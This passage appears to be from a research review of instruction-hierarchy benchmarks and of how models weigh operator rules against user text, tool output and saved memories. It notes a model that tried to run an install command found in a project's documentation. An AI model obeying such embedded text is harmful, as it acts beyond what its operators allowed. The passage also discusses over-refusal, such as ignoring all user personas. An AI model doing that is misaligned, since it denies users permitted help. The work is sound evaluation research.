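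The 14 open models include two sizes of gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to put system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. When gpt-oss followed one of the conflicting instructions, it usually followed the operator's policy over later text from the user, a tool or a saved note. Every Qwen model followed the later text in most such cases. Hierarchy training may explain the difference, but the model families differ in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't include a version of gpt-oss without that training.

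Laddha and colleagues also tested whether the message role itself gave the policy authority. They put the same policy at the start of the conversation, either in the real system or developer message or in a user message with a label naming its source. In tasks about tools and files, the policy won 6 to 49 percentage points less often in its real role than in the labeled user message, and this held for every model, including gpt-oss. This comparison is cleaner than removing all the markers at once because the policy's text and position stay the same. The result fits poorly with the aim of hierarchy training, which is to make models respect the role.

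Position also had a large effect. When the policy and the configuration file shared a system message, whichever came second took precedence only 11% to 36% of the time. If settings behave like configuration files, a product that pastes remembered preferences above the developer's rules in one message may give those preferences an unintended advantage. The three versions of the recipe test should therefore be run in both orders.

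Laddha and colleagues' scenarios could serve as a held-out test for models trained on synthetic settings, but they cover a narrow range of memories. These memories are notes with explicit instructions about things such as formats, file locations and the order of steps, so the scenarios don't test whether a model can infer a conflict from a biography.

### Tests that a builder could adapt

The benchmark in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) tests personas in one of its four domains. A higher-level message assigns the model one persona and a lower-level message assigns another. The model is asked to introduce itself, and a judge decides which persona the answer reflects. A builder could adapt this test for user settings by moving the second persona into a settings block. The benchmark's conflict-free version has no second persona,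 so the builder would also need to add compatible user personas, such as a pirate voice for a recipe assistant. Otherwise, a model that ignored every user persona would get a perfect score.

Moon and colleagues also varied the language of the instructions. Of 13 models, 12 followed the higher-priority instruction more reliably when the conflicting one was in a different language, and the average improvement across all 13 was 3 points. If a developer's rule is in English, a user's preference for French may therefore be harder to overrule when it is written in English than when it is written in French, so a test should include both.

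Benchmarks of remembered preferences have more realistic user data but no developer rule that overrides it. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) keeps a preference and a request fixed while changing the situation, so that the preference should guide only one of two answers. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. In one situation she has enough credit for a hand-poured cup, and in the other she can afford only coffee from the self-serve urn.

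The eight models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, often failed at this. When choosing from four prepared replies, they handled both situations correctly in 23.6% to 66.4% of the 1,227 pairs. When writing their own answers, they succeeded in 3.6% to 18.3% of the pairs that could be scored and used the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0%. That last range may be too high because the judge counted even implicit reliance on a preference as use. Even so, Claude Opus 5, which chose the urn coffee from the prepared replies, told the user in its own answer to skip the urn and buy coffee elsewhere later.

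This is another reason to test hierarchy training with answers the model writes itself. A builder could adapt Lu and colleagues' pairs by changing the developer's rule instead of the situation, as in the recipe test.

Other preference benchmarks could supply more varied cases. *BenchPreS* (2026) has ten detailed user profiles and tests whether a model applies only the remembered preferences that suit a given communication. On average, each context has 1.7 preferences to apply and 3.3 to set aside. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes preferences that a model should ignore, those that merely improve an answer and those it must follow. It treats forgetting that someone likes spicy food as a minor fault and recommending steak to a vegetarian as a serious one. An over-refusal test for stored settings should make the same distinction.

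*PersistBench* (2026) includes a prompt that forbids the model to mention health information from memory. A rule like this would suit the recipe assistant. If the developer banned only the mention of health information, the assistant could still use the diabetes entry to choose a low-sugar recipe, as long as it didn't say why. A model that had learned to refuse or ignore anything near a forbidden subject would probably fail to do this.

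*BenchPreS* tested whether models set aside preferences that didn't suit the context. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a later survey of agents with persistent memory, states that no preference benchmark gives credit for correctly declining to apply a preference the agent once held, which therefore seems too strong. But none of these preference benchmarks gives credit for declining to apply a preference because a developer's rule forbids it.

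Two agent benchmarks each have half of what such a test needs. In τ-bench, a customer-service agent must follow an authoritative company policy, but the customer states their wishes in live conversation. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) sets retrieved user memories against procedural documents but deliberately ranks neither above the other, so it can measure which source a model favours but not whether the model was right. Treating the documents as developer rules would give many of these conflicts a correct answer.

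The settings should come from real users where possible. *Offscript* (2025), which audits how well models follow custom instructions, mentions a collection of them from Reddit. Pairing those with the developer prompts that Mu and colleagues collected would give a test in which neither the custom instructions nor the developer prompts came from a template.

### Personas and facts recalled later

Nobody has shown that training on conflicts over format and language prepares a model for free-form personas or for facts that become relevant many turns later. Bolliger and Jäger tested stored settings, but only as short attributes. The benchmarks with fuller personas and memories haven't compared models before and after training on stored-setting conflicts.

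There are reasons to expect some benefit. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* trained models to transform text, and they improved on four benchmarks that look quite different from that task, including Moon and colleagues'. In one case, the original Qwen model tried to run an installation command it found in a software project's documentation. After training, it summarised the project and asked before installing anything. The paper groups its gains under rule following, task execution, safety and tool use, with no separate group for personas.

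*IH-Benchmark* suggests that models have some general ability to rank instructions. Across 32 model configurations, scores on conflicts between system and user messages correlated strongly with scores on conflicts between users and tools (r = 0.83).

But models that follow one kind of rule may not follow another. In the system–user conflicts, the models kept to a permitted topic in 97.1% of cases on average, but included details that the system prompt required in only 68.7%. When the system prompt banned all tool use, they complied in 53.2%. A persona can affect topic, detail and actions at once, so a good score on language conflicts is weak evidence of how a model will handle a persona.

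A conflict is harder to recognise when it comes from a remembered fact. Suppose the recipe assistant's memory contains "Her mother does the cooking and reads only French." A helpful model might reasonably answer in French, even though the memory isn't an instruction. Training on "language: French" shows the model what to do once it has found a conflict, but gives it no practice in finding this one.

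A long conversation could make the problem worse, though there is little direct evidence. Guo and colleagues used conversations with several turns, but the conflicts were between messages, not with saved facts. *PairPref* puts up to six rounds of unrelated conversation between the situation and the request, but the memories stay in a list that the model receives with every prompt. *IH-Benchmark* leaves longer conversations to a separate study, partly because a test of them would have to specify how instructions may change along the way.

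Bolliger and Jäger did find that scores dropped more between the first and second turns after training. MT-Bench, a general chat benchmark, follows each of 80 questions with another request, often to revise the first answer. The original Llama's average score, out of ten, fell by 1.04 points from the first turn to the second. It fell by 1.48 after standard DPO and by 1.75 with the bilateral margin. Bolliger and Jäger suggest that preference training makes the model commit to its first answer, but the drop was already 1.45 after the supervised stage, so preference training can't be the only cause. All of their training examples were single exchanges, which may have contributed.

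To test the effect of distance directly, a builder could have the user mention her mother in the first message, then ask for the recipe immediately, after ten turns or after thirty. Each distance would need one version in which the developer requires English and another in which French is allowed. If the model always answered in English when required to, the version allowing French would show whether it was still using what the user said about her mother or had lost track of it.
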